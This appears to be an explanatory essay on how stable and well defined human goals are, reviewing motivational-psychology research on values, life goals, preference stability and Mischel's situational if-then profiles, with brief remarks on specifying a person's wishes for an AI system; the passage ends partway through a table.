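# How stable and well defined are human goals? The evidence from motivational psychology

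## What a goal is and what a well-defined wish would require

Motivational psychology studies why people adopt, pursue and abandon goals. Researchers have measured how long goals last, how much they vary with the situation, how often they conflict and how well people know their own. The results bear on how to act on someone else's behalf, a problem that doctors and trustees have long faced and that designers of artificial systems now face too.

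Suppose Anna has resolved to lose five kilos by the summer. At a colleague's birthday party, she wants a slice of cake. If a researcher asked her what matters most in her life, she would sincerely say health. A friend at the party who wants to do as Anna wishes could go by her resolution, her desire for cake, or the value she places on health. These conflict over whether she should have the cake, and it isn't obvious that any one of them counts as her wish.

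### From the cake to the value of health

Psychologists have separate words for the three. The craving is a desire, a want felt in the moment that may or may not serve Anna's other aims. The five kilos are a goal. Elliot and Fryer, whom *On Having a Goal* quotes at length, complained that psychologists use this word constantly and seldom define it. The two define it as a mental representation of a future object that one is "committed to approach or avoid". Commitment separates the five kilos from the cake, since Anna never resolved to want cake. Health, as she ranks it against other things in life, is a value, an abstract aim that a person considers more or less important across situations. People do not reach a value as they reach a target weight. *Aiming at a Moving Target*, a paper on conflict between personal goals, treats values such as security as guidelines for setting goals, with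 no end state of their own.

A motive is an underlying disposition to care about a whole class of experiences, such as doing things well or being close to others. Psychologists call a motive explicit if people ascribe it to themselves in a questionnaire, and implicit if psychologists infer it from the stories people tell about pictures.

Goals form a hierarchy. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (Höchli, Brügger and Messner, 2018) describes three levels. "Do 40 push-ups on Wednesday afternoon" is on the lowest level and serves "be in good physical shape" on the middle level. Being in good shape, along with sleep and a decent diet, serves "be healthy" at the top. People pursue a goal through the goals below it and for the sake of those above it. Values sit above the highest goals, though the boundary is blurred and many researchers use the two terms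 interchangeably.

A preference can sit on any rung of this ladder. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses the word for everything a person wants, in four layers from short-term urges through practical goals and commitments of identity to values. Philosophers and economists usually mean something narrower. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a preference is a subjective comparison of the form "Anna prefers X to Y", where X and Y can be snacks or ways of life. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things such an ordering can represent: a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. Anna might choose cake over an apple and enjoy it more, but judge the apple to be the better choice. Whether she "prefers" the cake then depends on which meaning is intended.

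### Specifying a wish for an artificial system

Someone who wants an artificial system to act on Anna's wish can write the wish down or learn it from choices. The written version can be an instruction that Anna types or a standing document of principles that a developer composes. To learn from choices, a program takes people's comparisons between pairs of options and fits a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Developers then train the system to make that number large.

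A written instruction seems less demanding than a reward function, but "help me to be healthy" doesn't specify what to do about the cake. Whatever the system does about it, it relies either on a ranking that Anna has or on one that it has made up for her. Both approaches therefore depend on a ranking, but a reward function makes it clearer what that ranking would have to be like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that learned rewards treat people's preferences as static, complete and independent of context. Their objection suggests that a well-defined wish would require preferences that do have these three properties.

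### Five requirements

First, the wish has to determine a choice between the options. A rule that assigns a number to every outcome can compare any two of them. Decision theorists call this property completeness, meaning that for any A and B, the person finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A. Anna's friend doesn't need a complete ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can choose without ranking the other four. But the friend does need an answer for the options that come up, and it may be missing for different reasons. Perhaps Anna hasn't thought about it, and would form a ranking if she did. Perhaps she could settle it in several ways, none of them dictated by her present attitudes. Or the considerations may have no common scale, as when a person cannot say whether the death of one friend would be worse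 than the death of two acquaintances.

A gap of this last kind differs from a tie. If Anna were exactly indifferent between two jobs, a small rise in the salary of one would make her prefer it; if she cannot compare them, it probably won't. Forced choices hide this difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual way of collecting preference data because people must always pick one option and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that when a choice is hard because the chooser has no preference, the choice cannot reveal one. A partial solution is to accept any option that no other option beats. This rule allows for gaps, but it often leaves several options, so something other than Anna's wish has to decide between them.

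The wish must also order the options without going round in a circle. Suppose Anna prefers cake to an apple, an apple to nothing, and nothing to cake. No three numbers can represent this ordering, and since every option loses to another, even the tolerant rule selects none of them. The classic argument that such preferences are irrational imagines a stamp collector who has them about three stamps and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps with a dealer, she has her original stamp back and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will keep finding each swap worth some money whatever has happened before, which a critic may well doubt. But even if nobody exploits her, a system that has to choose for her can't use these preferences to pick an option.

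The ranking should also stay the same when the options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this invariance and illustrate it with an experiment by McNeil and colleagues on treatments for lung cancer. Some respondents read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation, all live through the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. Others read the same figures as deaths: 10 and 66 for surgery, none and 78 for radiation. Radiation was favoured by 18 per cent of those who read the survival version and 44 per cent of those who read the mortality version. Experienced physicians were at least as susceptible as patients. Because each group saw only one version, the experiment can't show which individuals would have switched,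 but the wording seems to have determined the choice for roughly a quarter of respondents. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, discusses a parallel requirement called procedure invariance, which is that equivalent ways of asking, such as choosing and pricing, should yield the same order.

Invariance covers only descriptions that the person would, on reflection, recognise as the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the bowl, but takes one when there is also an orange. There is nothing wrong with this, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking an apple and leaving an orange.

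A wish also has to last long enough to be acted on, which takes a few minutes for the cake and decades for a pension. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then change their minds as the time approaches. Anna may tell an assistant on Monday to order her fruit for Friday's party and be cross about it on Friday. It is unclear whether she has changed her wish or lost sight of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate changes that come from learning from those that come from drift or from deliberately adopting a new way of life. When the change comes from learning, the assistant can at least aim at what a better-informed Anna would want. When it comes from drift or a new way of life, the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one, so more information won't help the assistant choose between them.

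Finally, somebody has to be able to find out what the wish is from what the person says or does. Other motives, such as a concern for privacy or status, can affect what people report. Behaviour depends on what people believe as well as what they want, so Anna may choose a muffin because she wrongly thinks it has little sugar. The same behaviour also has too many possible explanations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A liking for apples would explain this, but so would a bizarre rule that awards a point only for that exact sequence of purchases.

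A wish can meet these requirements in one setting and fail them in another. People buying groceries or planning a trip mostly know how to weigh quality against cost, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can fairly summarize what people want in such cases. They doubt that it can do so for a system that would assist one person across their whole life.

### What "stable" means in numbers

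Much of the psychological evidence is about stability over time, and "stable" has several meanings in this research. Suppose five people rate the importance of health from 1 to 10, then rate it again a year later. The table shows two possible sets of second ratings.

| | First rating | Second rating, if all drop a point | Second rating, if the order turns over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 8 | 3 |
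| Ben | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| David | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Eva | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Average | 6.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Correlation with first rating | | 1.00 | −.97 |

Rank-order stability is the correlation between the two sets of scores, which shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. It is perfect when everyone drops a point, even though all five people have changed. Mean-level change is the change in the average score. If the five people exchange scores so that their order reverses, mean-level change is zero, although four of them have changed a good deal.

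Traits with similar rank-order stability can differ widely in how much their averages change. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* compared 244 students in their first and sixth years. Agreeableness had a rank-order stability of .50 and rose on average by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift, while openness had a stability of .62 and its average hardly moved. These are traits rather than goals, but the same distinction between rank order and average applies to goals. It also explains how researchers can seem to contradict each other. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, analysed eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that average trait levels change over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. That finding is compatible with high correlations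 over the same years.

Someone acting for Anna needs to know whether her own priorities stay in the same order, which neither figure quite measures. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference with two questions: whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, and whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence. Only the second question is about how Jack ranks his own values, and psychologists call the stability of that ranking ipsative stability.

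Within-person variation is how much one person's state differs from one occasion to the next. If Anna rates her wish to eat sensibly five times in a week and gives 9, 3, 8, 2 and 8, her average is 6. The next week she gives 2, 9, 7, 4 and 8, and the average is 6 again. Her weekly average is steady, but it is a poor guide to how strongly she wants to eat sensibly at any given moment.

All such figures contain measurement error, because people misread items, tick the wrong box or answer in a passing mood. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. If reliability is .80 at both times, a large group in which nobody had changed would still show a correlation of only about .80. Spearman's correction therefore divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed .60 becomes .60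 / √(.80 × .80) = .60 / .80 = .75.

The corrected figure is only as accurate as the reliability estimate used to calculate it. If the true reliability had been .70, the corrected figure would have been .86. *Group and individual stability of three parenting dimensions* notes that the method suffers when researchers overestimate reliability or when errors at the two times are related. The correction also doesn't remove a lasting bias. If Eva always plays down her interest in health, her scores will agree over time partly because she plays it down each time. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of a personality questionnaire, addresses this by using ratings from other people. It divides the correlation between an informant's rating and a later self-rating by the correlation between informant and self-ratings from the same occasion.

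### Four views of what Anna wants

Psychologists disagree about what such measurements capture, and the evidence includes four views. The first is that lasting aims lie beneath changing wants, so Anna's concern for her health persists, as Höchli and colleagues expect of goals high on the ladder, while her diets and cravings come and go. The second is that goals vary predictably with the situation, so Anna wants one thing at a party and another at the gym. The third is that each person has two sets of motives, so what Anna says about herself and what she finds rewarding can diverge for years without her noticing. The fourth, which Slovic describes, is that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, so Anna may have had no preference between the cake and the apple until her friend held out the plate.

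## The view that lasting aims lie beneath changing wants

Over ten years, Anna might take up running, stop after a knee injury, swim for two winters and abandon three diets. Her goals in one year would have little in common with her goals five years earlier. But if someone asked her each time why she bothered, she might always answer that she wanted to be healthy. The first of the four views holds that health is her real aim, and that the swimming and the diets are ways of reaching it. A friend acting for Anna should then serve that lasting aim rather than her wish for cake, or even her goal of losing five kilos.

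This view is right only if people have lasting aims and their passing goals serve those aims. Psychologists have decades of evidence that something lasts, but much less evidence that passing goals serve it.

### How a goal can outlast the means to it

Buchinger (2023), in *Life Goals Across Adulthood and Old Age*, a dissertation on German survey data, cites Powers (1973) and Carver and Scheier (1981) among those who developed the idea of a ladder of goals, like the one that runs from push-ups to being healthy. Powers borrowed the feedback loop from engineering. A thermostat has a target temperature, measures the actual one and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Powers proposed that behaviour works in the same way, with many loops stacked in levels. Only the lowest loops move muscles, and each higher loop acts by setting the target for the one below it.

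Suppose Anna's highest target is to be a healthy person, and she notices that she gets out of breath on the stairs. The gap between this target and her present condition produces a lower target, to exercise three times a week, which in turn produces another, to run on Tuesday evening. When she injures her knee, she can no longer run, but the gap remains, so she picks a different lower target, such as swimming. Someone who recorded only her Tuesday plans would report that she had changed her mind, even though her highest target had stayed the same.

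The model therefore predicts that when a means fails, people will look for another means to the same end, and that they will give up the end much more reluctantly than the means. If Anna replaced running with Italian classes, this would count against the claim that she ran for her health, unless the classes served some still higher aim that running had also served. That exception is a weakness in the model, because with enough levels almost any two activities share an aim.

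### Schwartz's circle of values

The ladder doesn't show what is at the top. The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten values that he expected to find in everyone, though people rank them differently. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values near each other and incompatible ones opposite (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023, *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*). Universalism and benevolence, which concern the welfare of others, form a group called self-transcendence. Opposite them are achievement and power, which form self-enhancement. Security, conformity and tradition form conservation, which is opposite openness to change, made up of self-direction, stimulation and hedonism.

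Values conflict when acting on one works against the other. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) gives two examples. The first is between universalism, the aim of protecting all people and the environment, and power, the aim of dominance over people and resources. The second is between conformity, which requires restraining impulses that would violate social expectations, and self-direction, which requires independent thought and action. Someone can hold both values in a pair but will often have to favour one.

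*Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026) also uses the circle to predict how values change. When a value becomes more important to someone, compatible values should rise with it and conflicting ones may fall. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, a four-year study, found changes that followed this pattern. Scoring can produce part of the pattern, however. People tend to call every value important, so researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings, as Smallenbroek and Stanciu do. A rise in one adjusted score then requires a fall in at least one other, so only the position of the falls on the circle is evidence for Schwartz's theory.

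More recent evidence suggests that values settle into the circle over time. *Value incoherence precedes value change* (2025) pooled 13 longitudinal samples of children and adolescents from seven cultures, 7,126 participants in all. When a participant's values fitted the circle poorly at the start, those values changed more afterwards. If adults' values mostly fit the circle, this would help explain why they change less than children's.

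### Life goals between 18 and 40

*Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood* (Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins, 2004) analysed ratings by 298 students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. Six times over four years, the students rated the importance of life goals such as having children, becoming wealthy and helping others in need. Students who valued a goal more than their peers did at the start generally still did at the end, although the average importance of most goals fell.

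In *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals*, Atherton and colleagues (2020) reported correlations of .70 to .89 from one college year to the next. They also asked 251 of the original 508 students to rate the goals again at about age 40. The table shows the correlations between ratings at different ages and the change in each average over the whole period, in standard deviations.

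| Goals | Correlation, 18 to 22 | Correlation, 22 to 40 | Correlation, 18 to 40 | Change in average, 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | .65 | .62 | .57 | −0.38 |
| Economic | .67 | .49 | .36 | −0.16 |
| Family and relationships | .58 | .68 | .58 | −0.13 |
| Hedonistic | .55 | .44 | .41 | −0.14 |
| Political | .50 | .50 | .46 | −0.40 |
| Religious | .80 | .65 | .63 | −0.19 |
| Social | .63 | .49 | .44 | −0.08 |
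| Average correlation | .63 | .55 | .49 | |

The correlation of .49 is not far below the .55 that Atherton and colleagues found for personality traits over the same years. But the square of .49 is .24, so the differences between the students' goals at 18 account for only about a quarter of the differences at 40. These correlations are already corrected for measurement error, so careless answers can't explain much of the rest. For economic goals the share is 13 per cent, so someone who knew that Ben cared more about money and career than his classmates did at 18 would know little about how he compared with them at 40.

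Comparing the columns gives a better argument for lasting aims. The ratings at 18 and 40 are more closely correlated than they would be if the students' goals had simply drifted. With simple drift, the students' past would affect their position at 40 only through their position at 22, so the correlation between 18 and 40 would be the product of the correlations for the two shorter periods. For the averages, that is .63 × .55 = .35, but the actual figure is .49. It exceeds the product for all seven goals, though only just for economic ones (.36 against .33). So the ratings at 18 help predict the ratings at 40 even when the ratings at 22 are known. One would expect this if each person had a lasting level of concern for religion, say, and moved away from it and back as circumstances changed. A passing mood on the day of the survey could produce some of the same pattern, and with 251 people the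 comparisons for single goals are rough.

The average ratings fell for every goal. Atherton and colleagues suggest that people drop some goals to save time and energy for others, and that they may already have reached some of their goals by 40. People who reach a goal can rate it as less important without losing the aim behind it. For example, a happily married woman may no longer rate getting married as important but may still care a great deal about her marriage.

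The studies by Roberts and colleagues and by Atherton and colleagues used the same cohort at one university, so they don't independently confirm each other. According to Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements*, researchers in a separate study followed two representative samples of 485 and 1,339 young people in Iceland for 12 years from adolescence. They also found relatively high rank-order stability, and most goals again became less important.

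Much larger samples come from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same households repeatedly since 1984. Buchinger, Richter and Heckhausen used data from 52,052 adults to estimate how the average importance of nine life goals changes with age (*The Development of Life Goals Across the Adult Lifespan*). The importance of career success and of having children followed the ages at which people usually build careers and families, but the importance of self-fulfilment did not. Buchinger, Entringer and colleagues (2024) studied individual differences in change among 55,040 people over 13 years (*Codevelopment of Life Goals and the Big Five Personality Traits*). People whose personal-growth goals became more important also tended to become more open to experience. The links were weak to moderate, but they suggest that goals change partly along with personality.

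Buchinger's dissertation also has evidence that a goal can matter long after people adopt it. Among adults who remained childless, those who had given priority to having children when they were between 18 and 30 had worse mental health in midlife. Those who came to care less about it fared better. The goal lasted long enough to make people unhappy, but they could give it up, even though having children is about as high in the hierarchy of goals as a concrete goal can be.

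### Values over two decades

Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values are "not stable across the lifespan", whereas theorists have often assumed that values settle in early adulthood. The study's data support its conclusion for averages but are more mixed for individuals.

One of their samples consists of 242 German peace activists and sympathisers, who rated ten values six times between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. Correlations between consecutive ratings, about three and a half years apart, ranged from .48 to .69 for the four groups of values. The average for conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Self-transcendence rose slightly and self-enhancement fell slightly, while openness to change dipped in the participants' thirties and then recovered.

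More than 40 per cent of the variation in these ratings was within people, but differences in people's long-term trends accounted for only 3 to 6 per cent. Most of the remaining within-person variation was movement around each person's own level and measurement error, which is probably large because each score combined only two or three ratings. The activists' values seem to have fluctuated a good deal, with little long-term drift, though a straight trend line would miss someone whose values changed direction twice.

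The other sample consists of 7,833 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, who answered in some of eight waves between 1990 and 2016. The correlations were between .35 and .55 over two years when they were in their early twenties, and between .56 and .72 over four years when they were in their forties. People's rankings relative to one another therefore became more stable with age, even though the later interval was longer. Average self-enhancement also fell, while average conservation rose.

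The panel doesn't use Schwartz's questionnaire, so Smallenbroek and colleagues had to score "conservation" from two ratings, the importance of a happy partnership and the importance of having children. Both ratings rose during the years when many people start families, so the rise need not reflect a growing respect for tradition. Both are also among the nine ratings that Buchinger and colleagues analyse as life goals, which means the evidence on lasting goals and the evidence on lasting values come partly from the same answers.

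Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 Dutch adults over 11 years and found that universalism became relatively more important throughout adulthood, and that values changed more in younger people. They also cite earlier studies in which values correlated at .75 on average over six weeks and at .56 over one to two years. Few people's values change much in six weeks, so .75 is a rough guide to the reliability of the questionnaires. Using Spearman's correction for unreliability, stability over one to two years is .56 / .75, or about .75. This estimate is only approximate because the figures come from different samples. *A Systematic Literature Review of Longitudinal Studies Assessing Schwartz's Value Orientations* covers 25 adult samples and reports moderate to high rank-order stability, even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions.

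Averages across all values may also hide how steady a person's main ones are. For *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (2024), Lake, Bardi and colleagues showed 2,875 Australian adults 21 sets of five values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each set. The same people repeated the task two years later. Correlations between the two rounds averaged .55 for the 20 values, compared with .75 for personality traits. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found a smaller gap between values and traits over three years, using different scales.

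Lake and colleagues then estimated how closely the first and second scores were related at different levels of importance. For the value of power over resources, the estimate was .25 at the 20th percentile of importance and .92 at the 80th. Across all values, the average at the 80th percentile was .77, about the same as for traits. Perhaps the values Anna cares about most hardly change, and overall stability looks lower because the ones she cares little about change more.

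This is probably the best evidence that people have a stable core, but there is an exception. Stability did not keep rising with importance for benevolence, and security showed a less consistent pattern than most values. At the 80th percentile, stability was .50 for caring for others, being dependable and the security of society. The rule therefore fails for the two values that the sample as a whole ranked highest, benevolence and security. Lake and colleagues suspect that social norms push people towards these values however much they personally care about them.

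### The order of one person's priorities

Most of these figures compare people with one another. A study of romantic ideals also looked at whether each person's own priorities stayed in the same order.

In 2006, single adults in a Berlin speed-dating study rated how important 58 characteristics were in an ideal partner. About 13 years later, 204 of them rated the same list again for *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences* (Driebe, Stern and colleagues, 2023). The researchers grouped the characteristics into eight dimensions, such as warmth, status and humour. Rank-order stability averaged .42, ranging from .31 for warmth to .47 for both status and adventurousness.

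Driebe and colleagues also correlated each person's eight scores in 2006 with the same person's scores 13 years later. The correlation is high if someone who put warmth first and status last still does. It averaged .73, but much of that reflects what nearly everyone wants. On a five-point scale, the average rating was above 4 for warmth and below 3 for status on both occasions, so anyone with typical ideals will appear consistent. When they removed the average profile, the correlation fell to .53. A similar adjustment lowered the three-year correlation for adolescents' values from .66 to .45.

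Average ratings changed little. Status rose by 0.22 standard deviations and warmth by 0.17, while attractiveness fell by 0.16. Rank-order stability was lower among people who had become parents since 2006 or intended to (.32) than among those without children or plans for them (.54). Parenthood may have changed what people wanted in a partner, or people whose ideals were changing anyway may have been more likely to have children. The changes participants perceived correlated at only .20 on average with the changes in their ratings, and they believed that status had become less important to them when it had become more important.

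### From a steady rating to a lasting aim

Even if someone rates an aim as equally important every year, we can't conclude that it motivates their projects. Suppose Anna had rated the importance of health 9 out of 10 every year since she was 18. She might still have swum because her friends did and dieted because of a remark by her sister. She might also approve of health as many people approve of learning the piano, without doing much about it.

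Evidence about projects is scarcer. Dunlop, Ban and McAdams (2017), in *Studying the Motivated Agent Through Time*, had people list their own goals instead of rating a fixed set. The study followed 145 young adults, who listed their goals three times over three years, and 163 midlife adults, who did so annually over four. The researchers sorted the goals into categories such as achievement, intimacy, health and travel, and found moderate rank-order consistency in both groups. If Anna writes "run a marathon" one year and "drink less wine" the next, both count as health. People's lists can therefore keep much the same emphasis while the items on them change, as the hierarchy predicts. But this doesn't show that Anna replaced one way of pursuing health with another, since she may want to drink less because wine has become expensive.

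Broad categories also make stability easier to find. When Driebe and colleagues compared profiles across all 58 characteristics instead of eight dimensions, the distinctive correlation fell from .53 to .40. They attribute the difference to measurement error, which averages out when researchers combine several ratings. Changes within a category may also cancel out. A person's score for openness could stay the same while she became more curious and less adventurous. PsyPost's *How your personal values change as you age* reports on a study in which older people placed more importance on conservation and younger people on openness to change, but the patterns among 20 narrower values were more complex and sometimes contradictory.

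Even if an abstract value lasts and affects what a person does, it may not be enough to decide between two acts. Suppose Anna ranks health above benevolence, and the colleague whose birthday it is has baked the cake herself. The ranking doesn't imply that the slightest gain in health outweighs any amount of hurt feelings. To decide about the slice, her friend would need to know how much of one value Anna would give up for a given amount of the other, which an importance rating doesn't show. A single value can also support either act. Benevolence might be a reason to take a slice to please the baker, or to leave the last one for someone who arrives late.

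People's aims might also be stable because their surroundings are. Nerstad, Buch and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Individuals' Definitions of Success*, surveyed cadets at three Norwegian military academies three times over two years. Some cadets defined success as mastering skills and others as outperforming their peers. These definitions were fairly stable, but so was the cadets' view of what their academy rewarded, and cadets who saw an emphasis on effort and learning were more likely to define success as mastery. If the same holds for life goals, a man who cares about his career at 30 and at 40 may do so partly because he still works among people who care about theirs. The lower stability of partner ideals among parents would fit this explanation. But surroundings can't fully explain the stability, because adults mostly keep their rank relative to others on values even when their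 circumstances change a great deal.

Defenders of lasting aims can accept much of this. In the model of Powers and of Carver and Scheier, an aim selects acts only through lower goals and a person's view of her situation, so "be healthy" does not by itself settle whether she eats the cake. An abstract aim can still rule out many acts, and knowing it can help a friend find a substitute when a plan falls through. If the pool is closed, for example, it is more useful to know why Anna swims than to know that she swims on Tuesdays.

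They can also cite evidence that people tend to act on values they hold strongly. Lake and colleagues describe an earlier study of theirs that compared the importance people gave to tradition with how traditionally they behaved a year later. The correlation was .63 at the 90th percentile of importance and .22 at the 10th. People who value tradition highly therefore seem to act on it, not just profess it. This evidence is less helpful in Anna's case if she cares roughly equally about her health and her colleagues.

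A more direct test would follow people whose means to an end had failed and see what they did next. The childless adults in Buchinger's study are in a similar position. If having children had been a way to satisfy a deeper aim, such as caring for someone, those who gave up the goal should have looked for other ways to satisfy that aim. Their improved well-being fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with their having stopped wanting something they couldn't have.

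### Whether basic needs are wants

In self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan instead propose three needs for the top of the ladder: autonomy, or acting by one's own choice; competence, or being effective at what one does; and relatedness, or closeness to other people. Anna's swimming might then matter because she is getting faster and meets friends at the pool. Unlike values, which differ between people and shift with age, these needs are supposed to be the same for everyone throughout life.

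The main evidence is that, in very different societies, people who have more of these experiences report greater well-being. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures*, surveyed 1,051 young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being even after accounting for the other two, and the associations were similar in all four countries. Participants reported their need satisfaction and well-being in the same survey, so some of the association may arise because happy people judge their freedom and friendships more favorably.

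Chen and colleagues also asked how much participants wanted these experiences, and found that the strength of the desire made no detectable difference to the benefit. Participants with little desire for autonomy, for example, seemed to benefit from it as much as those who longed for it. This fits Deci and Ryan's view of needs as nutrients, since a sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C whether or not he has heard of it. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to find people's lasting wishes in their needs. If a need can be just as strong in someone who doesn't want what would satisfy it, we can't infer that everybody has the wish from evidence that everybody has the need.

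Other psychologists think the two are connected. An older tradition uses "need" for a motive that is stronger in some people than in others, including implicit motives. Sheldon and Gunz (2009) argued in *Psychological Needs as Basic Motives, Not Just Experiential Requirements* that Deci and Ryan's needs are motives too, because people who are short of one of these experiences tend to want more of it. On this account, loneliness usually makes people want company.

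Needs and wishes aren't connected reliably enough for a friend to treat a need as a wish. Suppose Anna says she wants to spend her birthday alone, but her friend has good reason to think company would make her happier. If he invites people round, he may well be giving her what she needs. But he would be doing as she wishes only if she also wanted company and was mistaken, or not frank, about wanting to be alone.

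## The view that goals vary with the situation in regular ways

Suppose Anna always accepts cake at office parties and always refuses it at her parents' house, where her mother comments on her weight. According to the second view, this pattern is stable. Office parties bring out her wish to be a good colleague, meals at her parents' house bring out a wish to be left alone, and both will probably do so again next year. A friend who averaged these observations would conclude that she has a moderate interest in cake, which would be wrong in both places. He should instead learn what she wants in each kind of situation, rather than look for one aim she has in all of them.

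### Lewin's forces and Mischel's correlations

The German-American psychologist Kurt Lewin pictured a person's surroundings as a field of forces that attract her to whatever would satisfy a present need and repel her from whatever threatens her. In his view, her behaviour depends on all the forces acting on her at that moment. In one of his examples, someone who means to post a letter notices every letter box in the street, but once she has posted it the boxes no longer attract her, though neither they nor her character has changed. Lewin summarised this as B = f(P, E), meaning that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment together. On this account, a list of a person's wants is incomplete unless it includes where she is and what she has just done.

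For a long time most personality psychologists assumed that a conscientious child would be more conscientious than other children in the classroom, on the playground and at home. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel argued that the evidence contradicted this, since correlations between people's behaviour in different situations were mostly between .1 and .3. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes an early study with disappointing results. In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb collected daily records on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much of the time each boy talked at table or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14, so a boy's behaviour in one situation accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences between boys in another.

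Mischel's book started the person-situation debate, in which psychologists argued through the 1970s and early 1980s about whether people's characters or their circumstances explain more of what they do. Mischel's position was that people do differ in lasting ways, but that researchers had looked for the differences in the wrong place. Many read him as denying that personality exists. He recalls a student telling him that a state licensing exam gave "Mischel" as the correct answer to a question about which psychologist does not believe in personality.

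### How a situation activates a goal

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, tried to explain how a person with a stable personality could behave so changeably. In their model, a personality is a network of five kinds of mental unit: ways of categorising people and events, beliefs and expectations, feelings, goals and values, and the plans and skills a person can use. These units activate or inhibit one another. The strengths of the connections differ between people but stay much the same within each person. The situation determines which units become active.

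At the party, Anna notices mainly that a colleague is offering her something he baked himself. She interprets this as a friendly gesture. That interpretation activates an expectation (he will be hurt if she refuses), a feeling (warmth towards him) and a goal (to be a good colleague), and it inhibits her goal of losing five kilos. The active goal then activates plans she knows how to carry out, such as taking a small slice and praising it. Her praise leads him to offer her another slice, which changes the situation.

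The steps don't have to run in this order, and they can feed back into each other. Mischel and Shoda describe someone waiting for the results of medical tests. Signs of danger make him anxious, and the anxiety makes him look for more signs of danger. His belief that he can't control the outcome adds to the anxiety. Soon he is acting defensively, although nothing around him has changed.

The same event can activate different goals in different people. Mischel discusses people who are especially sensitive to rejection. If a partner pays attention to someone else, they tend to see a threat of abandonment and may try to control the partner. Narcissists seem to treat similar situations as a chance to show how good they are. Rejection-sensitive people may still be no angrier than others overall, and can be unusually caring when nothing threatens them, so a questionnaire about their general level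 of anger could miss what distinguishes them.

The result is an if-then profile. If a colleague offers Anna food, then she wants to please him, and if her mother does, then she wants to be left alone. The "if" refers to what a situation means to the person, so "in the office kitchen" would be a poor description of it. Anna might want to please a colleague who offers her soup at his home, but have no such wish when she is alone in the office kitchen with a leftover cake.

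Mischel and Shoda also ran a computer simulation in which they gave 100 imaginary people different networks and exposed each of them to 15 situations. Most produced stable profiles, with an average stability of .66, though that figure depends on how much randomness the simulation included. Some of the imaginary people showed more of the simulated behaviour than others on average, even though no unit in any network represented a general tendency towards it. If real people are like this, a person's steady average could be a by-product of how she responds to one situation after another, rather than the result of a steady aim.

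### Five situations at a summer camp

The main test of the if-then idea is a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Wright, which Mischel and Shoda describe in detail. The participants were children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp that treated behaviour problems, particularly aggression. Over six weeks, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours.

To find out which situations mattered to the children, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe campers they knew well. They collected the conditions in these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions grouped mainly by whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. From these the researchers chose five situations that they could record as they happened: a peer teasing or threatening the child, an adult giving a warning,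 an adult imposing a time-out, a peer making a friendly approach, and an adult offering praise.

Most children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them, so a child who follows this pattern reveals little about himself. The researchers therefore scored each child relative to the average for all the children in the same situation. One child was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression after an adult's warning, but below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Another was most aggressive compared with the other children when a peer was friendly.

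To test whether these profiles reflected more than chance, the researchers split each child's encounters into two sets, computed a profile from each, and correlated the two profiles. If the scores reflected only a child's general level of aggression plus random error, the correlations would average zero.

| Behaviour | Average profile stability, all five situations | Average profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
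|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
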